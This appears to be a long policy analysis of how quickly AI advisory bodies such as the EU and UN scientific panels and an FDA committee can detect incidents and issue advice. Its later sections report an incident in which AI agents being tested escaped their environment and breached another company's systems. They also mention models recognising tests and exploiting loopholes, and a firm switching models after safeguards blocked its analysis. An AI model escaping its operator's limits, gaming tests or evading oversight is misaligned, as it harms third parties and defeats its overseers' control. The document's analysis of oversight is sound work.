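A subject may get little time at a Board meeting. At the November meeting, the officials discussed recent AI capabilities and incidents, the automation of AI research, an industrial strategy, road tests of autonomous vehicles, AI literacy and the enforcement of bans on certain uses. They also heard from the chair of the scientific panel and a co-chair of the forum. The Irish presidency of the EU Council chaired that meeting, and the presidency passes to another country every six months. Under new rules, members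 will elect the Board's chair for two years, which should give the Board more continuity.

### A small pool of experts

The International AI Safety Report has a core group of writers who draft the text, a much larger group of specialists who contribute and comment, and advisers nominated by governments who review it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with its own technical staff, provides the secretariat. This arrangement requires less work from most of the people involved, because somebody who only comments on a draft does not have to attend a weekly meeting.

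Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the UN panel. He is also the only person on both the UN panel and the EU's scientific panel. Ressa told the General Assembly that the UN panel had relied on the safety report's synthesis of AI's effects and risks. This saved the panel work it had no time to do, and may partly explain how 40 people who barely knew each other could publish within four months.

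With so much overlap, the UN panel may miss the same things as the safety report, and readers could mistake two related assessments for independent confirmation. A new committee also adds less capacity than its membership suggests if it draws on the same few people.

### The FDA's committee and AI-enabled devices

The FDA announced its new Digital Health Advisory Committee in October 2023 (*Advisory Committee; Digital Health Committee; Establishment*, 2023). The chair's term began in August 2024, according to the FDA's *Roster of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*. The agency scheduled the first meeting, on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images, for 20 and 21 November 2024, 13 months after the announcement.

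The committee met again by video on 6 November 2025, from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. Its members considered the benefits and risks, what evidence a company should provide before selling such a device, and how to monitor the device afterwards. The two meetings lasted three days in total.

The FDA's public list of authorised AI-enabled medical devices grew from 950 in August 2024 to almost 1,250 in July 2025, or about 27 devices a month. The committee met once in those 11 months.

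FDA staff review individual devices, and the agency turns to this committee for advice on whole categories of product, so it would be unfair to say the committee fell 300 devices behind. One good recommendation about how to monitor mental health chatbots could apply to dozens of devices that nobody has yet built. But outside experts on a committee like this could not review each new AI product before patients use it, because reviewing 27 devices a month would require full-time members.

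The FDA also decides when the committee meets, and the committee's charter allows a calendar year to pass without a meeting. A member who sees a problem can write to the agency but cannot call a meeting. In September 2026 the FDA (2026) began a nationwide search for more experts to serve on its advisory committees. New members will widen the range of expertise, but the committees won't meet more often unless the agency calls more meetings.

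### Committees that ended or lost their members

Gaps between committees also make it harder to keep pace. The UN's earlier High-Level Advisory Body on AI started work in 2023 and ended in 2024 with a report that proposed the present panel. The panel did not meet until March 2026, so the UN had no expert body devoted to AI for at least 14 months. The Advisory Body ended because it had finished its task, but its members dispersed and the new panel had to work out its own methods from the beginning.

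In April 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board whose members included the heads of several leading AI companies. The department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including this nine-month-old board, on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office. The British government disbanded the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2023, after the members' terms had run out.

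A committee required by law can still end up without members. Congress required the National AI Advisory Committee in a 2020 act, so a president cannot abolish it without Congress. But the Secretary of Commerce appoints its members, and the first members' three-year terms ended in spring 2025 unless the Secretary renewed them. It is unclear whether the committee has any members now.

The FDA's committee will lapse two years after the agency files its charter unless the agency renews it. The UN panel's members serve until February 2029, but the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027. The panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report that year, so governments may have only one such report to judge it by.

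## How delay builds up between a problem and a committee's advice

The time between committee meetings accounts for only part of the delay. Somebody has to notice a problem and report it before the committee can discuss it, and afterwards somebody has to write the advice and act on it.

### The steps from problem to action

Suppose a company releases an update that makes its chatbot overstate the safe dose of a common painkiller. The detection delay runs from the release until a pharmacist notices a wrong answer some weeks later. She reports it to a regulator, whose staff pass it to the secretariat of an expert committee, and the case waits for the next agenda. The advice delay ends when the committee has deliberated, drafted its advice and sent it to the regulator. Users are still at risk until the regulator or the company acts.

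Public health officials already time each step in detecting, reporting and responding to outbreaks. Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) did this for 41 outbreaks and other health threats in five countries in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*. They dated detection to when any source first recorded the event, and notification to when a responsible health authority first received a report. They considered the response complete when officials had taken up to seven early actions, such as starting an investigation and confirming the cause in a laboratory.

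Detection took a median of 6 days but as long as 157, while the median was 0 days for notification and 8 for the response. Most obstacles to detection arose in clinics and communities, often because health workers did not suspect the disease. Obstacles to notification and response were most common in district and state offices. Faster work in those offices would not have helped with a disease that no clinic had recognised.

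Small chances of delay at each step also add up. Thai health officials aim to detect an event within 7 days, report it within 1 day and respond within 7 days. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* reports that they met these targets for 85%, 73% and 83% of 1,435 events in 2024 and 2025, but met all three for only half. That is roughly the share expected if delays at each step were independent, since 0.85 × 0.73 × 0.83 is about 0.52.

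### Waiting for the next agenda

Suppose a committee meets at a fixed interval, T, and a report is equally likely to arrive on any day. The report's wait is then equally likely to be any length from zero, if it arrives just before the agenda closes, to T, if it arrives just after. The mean wait is T/2.

Irregular meetings make the mean wait longer. Pal, Kostinski and Reuveni (2021) explain why in *The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting*, using the example of a bus stop. A passenger who turns up at random is more likely to arrive during a long gap between buses than a short one, so long gaps count for more in the average. The mean wait is (T/2) × (1 + CV²), where T is now the mean interval and CV is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. When meetings are evenly spaced, CV is zero and the mean wait is T/2, the shortest possible for a given number of meetings.

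For example, a committee that meets twice a year might alternate between gaps of 91 and 273 days. Three-quarters of reports would arrive during the long gap and wait 136.5 days on average, and the rest would wait an average of 45.5 days. The overall average would be 114 days, compared with 91 if the meetings were evenly spaced. The formula does not apply if officials call a meeting because of the problem, since the meeting date then depends on the report.

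### A worked example

In this illustrative example, a committee meets every 182 days. Its secretariat closes the agenda 21 days before each meeting, and the committee publishes its advice 56 days after. Whoever notices a problem reports it the same day. The report waits an average of 91 days for the agenda to close, so the advice is published an average of 91 + 21 + 56 = 168 days after the problem is noticed. The delay ranges from 77 days for a problem reported just before the agenda closes to 259 days for one reported just after.

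If a company releases a new model every 42 days, it releases four during the mean delay. OpenAI and Anthropic each release models less often than that, but together with Google they release them much more often.

The table shows how the delay changes if the committee meets more often or calls a special meeting. All figures except those in the last column are in days.

| Schedule | Mean wait for agenda to close | Agenda to meeting | Meeting to publication | Mean advice delay | Releases in that time |
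|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 182 days | 91 | 21 | 56 | 168 | 4.0 |
| Every 91 days | 45.5 | 21 | 56 | 122.5 | 2.9 |
| Every 30 days | 15 | 21 | 56 | 92 | 2.2 |
| Special meeting after 7 days | None | 7 | 56 | 63 | 1.5 |

Doubling the number of meetings cuts the delay by only 27%, because it shortens only the first term. Unless the committee also shortened the other two terms, its advice would take at least 77 days however often it met. The half-yearly committee could save about as much time without extra meetings by closing its agenda 7 days before a meeting and publishing 25 days after, which would make the mean delay 123 days.

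A special meeting removes the wait for an agenda, and writing the advice then takes 56 of the 63 days. A committee that gave its advice orally, as the British code allows in urgent cases, could finish within a week.

American law makes it harder to arrange a meeting within a week. Federal advisory committees must normally give 15 days' public notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. This requirement would lengthen the delay in the example from 63 days to 71. The President can allow shorter notice for national security reasons. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), an agency can also shorten the notice in "exceptional circumstances" if it publishes its reasons.

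### Problems that nobody has noticed

Meeting more often does not shorten the time before anyone notices a problem, and that time varies widely. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how long incidents took to appear in the reports collected by the AI Incident Database, a public archive. The median was one day for deepfakes after 2021, and the mean was 170 days for self-driving cars. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a few very late reports can raise a mean a great deal, but they show that some incidents take months to be reported.

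Even specialists in detection can take weeks to notice a problem. In computer security, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* put the median time that intruders went unnoticed at 14 days in 2025, up from 11.

AI faults can be particularly hard to spot because a wrong answer often looks like a right one. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, and nothing in the system checked the answer against the airline's policy. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites this case as an example of a failure that sets off no alarm. Of the 36 public incidents that Bajaj could verify, 53% were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The sample is small, and Bajaj treats some kinds of failure as silent by definition, which raises the figure.

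People, rather than automated monitors, detected 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI cloud services, compared with 13.7% in other services, according to *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025). Staff often had to reassign these reports to a different team, and incidents in the generative AI services took about 70% longer to resolve than those in other services.

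*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a further difficulty for outsiders. Signs of an incident may be spread across the developer, a cloud provider and the companies that build on the model, so nobody sees all of them. When the harm is diffuse, only the people it affects may be able to report it.

A company can struggle to find a fault even in its own product. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes, which lasted 34, 15 and 4 days before the company undid or fixed them. At first, staff found it hard to tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and their own tests did not reproduce the faults. The 15-day fault, a bug that made Claude keep losing its earlier reasoning,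 had passed several human and automated code reviews. All three faults were over before a special meeting in the worked example could have produced written advice.

A committee cannot make up for a long detection delay by working faster. If nobody notices a problem for 170 days, a committee that holds a special meeting will publish its advice on day 233. A committee that meets only every six months but receives a report of the problem after 14 days will publish sooner, on day 182 on average.

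### From advice to action

In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, an article about AI-controlled robots and other machines, Liu (2026) proposes that a government's delay ends only when officials do something substantive, such as changing an enforceable obligation or opening a formal review. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count.

By that test, the last step can be much longer than all the others. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found that several US federal AI provisions took more than a year from proposal to enactment, and one took 664 days. Adding that to the mean advice delay of 168 days would give a total of 832 days, which quarterly meetings would shorten by about 5%. But the 664-day provision concerned research fellowships in hydrology, so Congress had little reason to hurry.

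In the meantime, technical change can make a rule outdated. Some governments decide which models need stricter risk management by how much computing power was used to train them. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now also improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, which such a threshold does not measure.

Companies can act much faster than legislatures. Anthropic's third change was an instruction to Claude to keep its answers short, and the company withdrew it as soon as a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop in performance. How often a committee meets therefore matters most when the recipient of its advice can act within days.

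### Growth in use during the delay

More people may start using a faulty product while a case waits. If use doubles every d days, a delay of w days multiplies use by 2^(w/d). The delay w includes detection time, because people are using the product before anyone notices the fault.

Suppose use doubles every 84 days and someone notices the fault immediately. By the time the half-yearly committee in the example publishes its advice, use is four times its original level. With quarterly meetings it is 2.7 times that level, and with a special meeting 1.7 times. If nobody notices the fault for the first 84 days, each of these figures doubles, to eight times for the half-yearly committee.

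Total exposure also depends on how much people used the product during the delay. Adding up use over that period gives (d / ln 2) × (2^(w/d) − 1), measured in days of use at the original level. With immediate detection, this is 364 days for the half-yearly committee, 212 for the quarterly one and 83 for the special meeting. Quarterly meetings shorten the mean advice delay by 27% but reduce total exposure by 42%, so a modest saving of time reduces exposure more when a product is spreading quickly.

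This calculation works only while growth continues, and growth slows once most potential users have the product. It also assumes that harm rises in proportion to use, which may be wrong if the product is becoming safer. Abraham and colleagues found that the number of incidents involving self-driving cars in California stayed flat between December 2020 and November 2024. The rate per mile appeared to fall, but the fall was not statistically significant. A committee that sees only the number of incidents cannot tell whether a rise comes from a more dangerous product or from more use.

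### More cases than members can handle

In the example so far, the next agenda has always had room. If the half-yearly committee postpones a case to the following meeting, the mean advice delay rises from 168 days to 350. For the quarterly committee, it rises from 122.5 days to 213.5. A single postponement adds much less delay when meetings are frequent, but frequent meetings do not help if the committee is permanently overloaded.

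A committee might have 20 members who can each give it ten days a year. If each member spends two of those days in meetings, 160 working days remain between them. If each case takes 20 days of preparation, they can handle eight cases a year. If twelve arrive each year, the backlog grows by four a year, and after three years a new case joins a queue that would take 18 months to clear.

Meeting four times a year would make this worse unless members gave more time. Meetings would take up four of their ten days, leaving time to prepare only six cases. The committee could instead hire staff to do the preparation, combine similar cases or turn some away. The FDA's digital health committee avoids the problem by advising on whole categories of device.

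A committee also needs some spare time. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, cases arrive at random, take varying amounts of time and are handled one at a time. If the committee is busy half the time, the average wait is about as long as it takes to handle one case. If it is busy 90% of the time, the wait is nine times as long.

The queue can also form before a case reaches the committee. Sidhu and colleagues note that automated monitoring produces many alerts, which people then have to check. More sensitive monitoring may detect problems sooner but lengthen this queue, especially since frequent checks also raise more false alarms.

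### When problems arrive together

The T/2 result depends on reports arriving at random, but problems often cluster around releases. For example, Anthropic introduced its instruction to keep answers short on the day it launched Claude Opus 4.7.

Clustering barely affects the long-run mean wait if releases and meetings follow unrelated schedules. With a release every 42 days and a meeting every 182, releases fall at 13 evenly spaced points in the committee's cycle before the pattern repeats. The mean wait for the agenda to close is therefore within a week of 91 days for problems reported on release day. But problems from the same release arrive together, so they may all wait only a few days or nearly six months. They also compete for space on the same agenda, which makes postponements more likely.

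The mean wait changes if model releases and committee meetings follow the same cycle. Suppose a company releases a major model every 182 days, always a week after the committee's agenda closes. A problem reported on launch day then waits 175 days for the next closing date. If the committee moved its closing date to two weeks after the launch, the same problem would wait 14 days, without any extra meetings. Companies would have to share their launch dates well in advance, and a committee that follows several companies could not fit its calendar to all of them.

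The worked example also assumes that each step starts only when the previous one ends. In practice, a secretariat can collect evidence and prepare a draft while a case waits for its meeting, which could save several weeks of writing afterwards. A difficult case may take longer than in the example, because it waits another full interval if members cannot agree at the first meeting.

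## How well periodic reports stay current

A report starts to go out of date when its writers stop collecting evidence, usually weeks or months before publication. The first *International AI Safety Report* covered evidence up to 5 December 2024 and came out in late January 2025. Between those dates, OpenAI announced test results for o3, a model that did much better than earlier ones on hard problems in mathematics and programming. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, added a note warning readers that AI had gained capabilities since his team finished writing.

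World leaders asked for the report at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, and an interim version appeared in May 2024. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026 and covers evidence from before December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 between that cut-off and publication. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two days after publication, and the three largest companies have released 12 more flagship models since.

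When the second edition replaced the first, the newest evidence in the first was 14 months old. If the third edition keeps to the same schedule, the newest evidence available to readers will be eight months old on average. In eight months, the length of software tasks that AI can complete grows 2.2-fold if it doubles every seven months, and fourfold if it doubles every four months.

### Updates between editions

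Bengio's team tried to narrow this gap with two shorter reports, the Key Updates, in October and November 2025. In the first, *Capabilities and Risk Implications*, they explained that AI moves too quickly for one report a year, because important changes can happen within months or even weeks. That update covered the gains from training models to reason step by step, and the extra safeguards that several companies had adopted because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. The second covered technical safeguards and companies' risk management.

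The October update reached readers nearly four months before the next full edition, which covered the same developments. The update was worth having for anyone making a decision that autumn.

Bengio and colleagues also focused the second edition on risks from the most capable models. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, and left the broader questions to bodies such as the UN panel. A narrower report should be easier to keep current, although it covers the part of the field that changes fastest.

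### The February 2026 edition after ten months

A forecast about mathematics went out of date especially quickly. The February edition cited a survey about FrontierMath, a test of very difficult problems, in which experts gave AI an even chance of scoring 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Less than five months after that edition came out, the United Nations panel put the best score at 88% in its July report, already above the level forecast for 2030. The survey and the panel may have counted slightly different sets of problems, but that would hardly explain an error of several years.

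The same edition listed maths and science problems that require "novel insight" among the tasks that most experts agreed AI could not do. That statement was out of date within eight months. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

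The edition's projection for software work relied on a trend that had already changed. AI agents could complete 30-minute tasks about 80% of the time, and the length of these tasks was doubling every seven months. Bengio and colleagues wrote that if this continued, agents could handle tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The UN panel later reproduced an analysis by the research group Epoch AI showing that the doubling time had fallen from 6.6 months to 4.6 since October 2024. That change began more than a year before the edition's cut-off, but a new trend is hard to tell from noise until several more models are released.

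The difference matters for planning. Starting from 30-minute tasks at the end of November 2025, agents would reach eight-hour tasks in spring 2028 at the old rate, or in summer 2027 at the new rate, assuming the new rate also holds for an 80% success rate.

The edition was right about the direction of AI cyberattacks but not about the timing. It said that AI was particularly good at finding software vulnerabilities and that criminals and state-backed groups were already using it, but that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a whole attack by itself in the real world. That remained true until July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

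Whether the edition was also wrong about loss of control depends on the definition. It used the term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and said that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this. People did stop the agents in July, so the statement arguably still holds. The UN panel's more recent definition requires only that people have no dependable way to steer, limit or halt an autonomous system, which is much closer to what happened. Readers who don't compare the two definitions will think the evidence has changed more than it has.

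The edition also deserves credit for its warnings about testing. It reported that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, and the July breach happened during a test. It explained that agents are riskier than chatbots because people have less chance to intervene before a mistake does harm. Its account of the obstacles to oversight is still almost entirely current, since companies still keep important information to themselves and test results still don't reliably predict what a model will do in use.

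Statements about what AI could not yet do aged worst, because progress can only make them less true. Writers can reduce this problem by dating the evidence and stating the direction in which it is likely to be wrong. Bengio and colleagues did some of this, and described reviews like their own as "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field".

### The UN panel's preliminary report

The UN panel's report of 1 July 2026 covers more topics, including health, education, jobs, human rights and the environment. Its main finding is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. The panel also found that benefits depend heavily on local conditions. For example, AI helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and this saved patients' sight because a network of clinics could already treat them.

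The panel said it could not tell whether productivity gains on individual tasks would add up to gains for whole economies, or how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately created pandemic. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, and found little evidence about which work.

One passage in the UN report was partly out of date on the day of publication. It described how Anthropic's Mythos model had found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also said that developers had restricted such models to selected organisations. This was true of Mythos in April, but Anthropic had since released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Anthropic then temporarily suspended that model, but the suspension ended on the day the report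 came out.

The panel handled some other old evidence better. It cited a 2024 test in which AI agents outperformed human researchers on AI research tasks of up to two hours but did less well on eight-hour ones. It added that capabilities had since improved, so the results were "a floor, not a ceiling". A reader in December can still use that passage without being misled.

The panel warned about AI agents weeks before the breach at Hugging Face. It wrote that there was no scientific guarantee that agents would obey instructions, and that evidence of disobedience was accumulating. It also argued that institutions designed to oversee static models were poorly suited to systems that act in the world. The panel had not predicted the breach, but governments that read its report already had a description of the danger when the breach occurred.

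### The thematic briefs

The panel's preliminary report suggested thematic briefs on the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and uses of AI in fields such as finance and the courts. Neither of the two briefs the panel had released by late November covered any of these subjects. The first was about the July breach, which suggests that the panel can change its plans when something important happens.

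That brief appeared on 21 September, seven to twelve weeks after the breach. The special meeting in the worked example took about as long, producing advice in nine weeks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that three conditions for losing control had occurred together outside the laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Panel distinguished what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents, and did not predict a severe loss of control.

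Two weeks later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected to the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argued that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about the model, and had sidelined the established remedy of holding companies liable. They also questioned why the panel chose this incident first and complained that the panel's workings were opaque.

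The criticism is only partly fair, since the panel did say the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. But it called the training of agents the more serious concern, and experts can reasonably disagree about that. A longer review might have brought this disagreement into the brief. The brief that governments received in September gave only one interpretation, so they had to look elsewhere for the other.

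The second brief, on building AI capacity, should stay current for longer because a new flagship model is unlikely to overturn most of its content. According to UNIN, the panel found that countries do not have to build frontier models to benefit from AI, and that safety protections can be easier to bypass in languages with little training data. The panel recommended no single route, but gave examples of national training programmes, shared computing and local language resources.

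The panel's first full report should be ready for the second UN dialogue on AI governance, in New York in May 2027, according to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has released its...* (2026). Until then, governments have the preliminary report, which will be ten months old by that time, and any briefs the panel adds.

### The case for slow synthesis

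Many governments that need these reports have no faster source of independent advice. The United Nations panel noted that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. Even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to follow rapid change. For a ministry with no one to read the research, a ten-month-old summary is much better than a company's press release.

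A shared report also helps governments negotiate. The United Nations releases the panel's assessments to all member states at the same time so that they can join its AI dialogue on more equal terms. They may still disagree about policy, but they can spend less time arguing over whether a danger exists.

Slow synthesis also lets reports include disagreement among researchers. One American study found that employment had fallen by about 15%, in relative terms, among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Danish data showed almost no effect. The UN panel reported both, and inferred that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. An official who had seen only a news story about the American study would probably have been too confident in its result. Bengio and colleagues similarly cited a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance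 that six years of AI progress would soon be compressed into two. The median estimate was 20% among AI specialists and 8% among skilled general forecasters.

Time also helps to filter out bad evidence. The UN panel warned that companies exaggerate what AI does for them, a practice called "AI washing", especially when they announce layoffs. A monitoring system that counted such announcements as they arrived would give quick but misleading figures.

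A report's legitimacy also matters. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to review the February edition, while its writers kept full control of the text. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that balancing political legitimacy with scientific credibility has helped bring about collective action on climate and biodiversity, and that institutions lose their authority when they fail to maintain that balance. A small team could publish every month, but governments with no part in its work would find it easier to ignore.

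Everyone who relies on a shared baseline inherits its mistakes. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argued that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it, and that policies based on the report will leave them out too. If this is right, more frequent reports would repeat the error until somebody changed the definition.

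### Evidence that anyone used the reports

The defence of slow synthesis assumes that governments act on it, but there is little evidence that they do. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the February edition would inform discussions at a summit in India later that month. Australia's industry department describes Bengio and colleagues' findings on its website. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites both the February edition and the UN report. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) carried the warning from the panel's first brief on the day the brief was released. These examples show that the reports circulate, but not that any government has changed a decision because of them.

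Influence of this kind is hard to trace. Neither report recommends policies, so there are no recommendations to compare with later laws. An official may also learn something from a report and use it in a negotiation a year later without ever citing it.

Governments met in Geneva to discuss the UN report five days after its release, which gave ministries very little time to read it, consult other departments and change their positions. UN News reported that Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch, "We can no longer say we did not know." That is a reasonable claim about what governments have been told, but it is weak evidence of what they will do.

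### The climate panel's special reports

A slow report can still affect a decision, as one by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) did. Because the IPCC's full assessments take so long, it also publishes special reports on narrower questions. Governments asked for one on 1.5°C of global warming in December 2015, and the IPCC published it in October 2018. A week later, the British government asked its Committee on Climate Change, a standing expert committee with permanent staff, whether the country should tighten its emissions target. The committee recommended net zero by 2050 in May 2019, and the target became law in June.

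The special report took almost three years, far longer than either of the UN panel's AI briefs, yet Britain acted on it within nine months. One reason is that a national committee used the global findings to answer a specific question from a government. Another is that governments had approved the IPCC's summary line by line, which made it awkward for them to dispute the science afterwards. The AI reports are quicker partly because they skip this step, so governments have not committed to their findings in the same way.

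Bodies that report on AI could copy the use of national committees, but they could hardly copy the IPCC's timetable. The basic physics of warming did not change while the IPCC was producing its special report, but if the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it would grow about 29-fold in the same time.

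## The EU scientific panel and the July 2026 agent incident

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report warn governments mainly by publishing. The EU's 60-member scientific panel can also send the European Commission's AI Office a formal warning called a qualified alert, and the office then has two weeks to decide what to do. The panel was 37 days old when AI agents that OpenAI was testing began attacking another company's systems. The panel's response is the best evidence so far of how quickly it can work.

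### The grounds for an alert

Under *Article 90* of the AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, the panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". It may also send one if it suspects that a model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users. Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties, including assessing and reducing that risk and reporting serious incidents.

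"Reason to suspect" is a low standard. The panel can issue an alert without proving that a model has harmed anyone or waiting for researchers to agree, so alerts are better suited to early warning than consensus reports are.

### From suspicion to decision

Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, members can start preparing an alert at any time, without a request from the AI Office. If at least three members want a hearing with outside parties, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise one. Members can collect evidence there, but the hearing's conclusions become public. Only a rapporteur with enough support from other members can request unpublished company information, and the AI Office then has two weeks to accept or refuse the request. The Commission appoints the rapporteurs, so members acting on their own initiative may have to write their alert before they can question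 the company.

The alert must give a contact at the company, the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and anything else the panel considers relevant. At least 31 of the 60 members must support it. Because this is a majority of all members, not replying has the same effect as voting no, unless the panel's rules of procedure treat silence as consent.

The panel sends the alert through a secure online system, where it can also correct or withdraw the alert. The AI Office has two weeks to decide, starting when it has a complete alert. The Office can ask for more information at any time before deciding, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the answer arrives. Repeated requests could make the process much longer than two weeks.

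If the AI Office decides not to act on an alert, it closes the alert. The regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for company information, but not when it closes an alert. This is an odd omission, because experts who don't know why one alert failed will find it harder to write a better one.

If the office decides to act, it first informs the AI Board, the group of national officials. It can then request documents from the company or evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation to include access to the source code. The European Commission's *Article 93* covers the strongest measures, such as asking a company to reduce a serious risk, restrict the sale of a model or withdraw it. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold talks with the company, and the Commission can make any commitments the company offers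 during them legally binding. The two-week limit applies only to the decision to begin, so the later steps can take far longer.

The Commission can also take these steps without an alert. An alert adds a deadline, and it puts a majority of the EU's chosen experts on record, which would make inaction harder to defend.

### Who noticed the breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. This was a loss-of-control incident, meaning that an AI system acted outside the limits its operator set. OpenAI dated the start of the main attack to 8 July and its peak to 11–13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face's dates, published in an article a month earlier, run from 9 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives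 us 7 bullets*).

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. On Thursday 16 July, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", probably between 13 and 15 July, five to seven days after the attack began. It had used AI to detect and analyse the intrusion, but did not yet know whose agents were responsible. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that safeguards on frontier models blocked part of the analysis, so Hugging Face switched to GLM, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

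OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's internal monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on 19 July. The company found evidence against its own agents on 20 July and publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July. OpenAI took 11 days to notice a problem in its own test, and noticed it three days after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

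The delay looks worse if measured from the warning signs. Activity leading up to the breach began in May, at least seven weeks before the internal alert. OpenAI conceded in its incident report that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

An expert committee could hardly have noticed the breach first, because most of the evidence was in the two companies' logs. The table shows how long the later steps took.

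| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the main attack began | Days since OpenAI disclosed its role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Main attack begins | 0 | – |
| 13–15 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion | 5–7 | – |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it | 8 | – |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool flags unusual activity | 11 | – |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | 13 | 0 |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin | 25 | 12 |
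| 26 August | OpenAI and outside researchers publish reports | 49 | 36 |
| 21 September | The UN panel publishes its brief | 75 | 62 |
| 9 October | The EU panel holds a special meeting | 93 | 80 |
| 23 November | The EU panel holds its second regular meeting | 138 | 125 |

### Eighty days to a special meeting

According to the European Commission, the EU panel's special meeting on 9 October covered loss-of-control incidents, how well people can still monitor AI models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, gave the opening remarks.

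This meeting took place 93 days after the attack began, and more than nine-tenths of that time passed after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion. Instant detection would have saved a week at most. The special meeting in the worked example led to written advice within 63 days, while the EU panel took longer than that just to meet. The UN panel had published its brief 18 days before the EU panel met.

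Some of the delay is excusable. The panel had existed for five weeks when the attack began, and its members were still learning the job. On 3 August, the European Commission wrote in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that the panel had "recently held its first meeting". The Commission could not use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models until 2 August, and the special meeting came 68 days after that.

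The panel would also have had little published information to work from in July. Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original statement the next day. OpenAI did not publish its full 37-page report until 26 August. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a 91-page analysis based on about 1,300 records of what the agents had done. The panel took 44 days from that date, which is a much more reasonable delay.

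METR and Redwood could work faster than the EU panel because OpenAI invited them and supplied the records. But OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out the warning signs from May and the company's slow discovery afterwards. The EU panel has to get information through a legal process, but the company under scrutiny does not decide what the panel examines.

The panel also deserves credit for meeting outside its regular schedule. Its first two regular meetings were at least 16 weeks apart, and without the special meeting, members would have waited another 45 days, until 23 November, for their next formal session. But the regulation sets a time limit only for the AI Office, not for the panel, and no event automatically makes the panel meet. An incident this prominent could bring 60 experts together within three months, but a less prominent one might wait for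 the next regular meeting.

### What had changed by October

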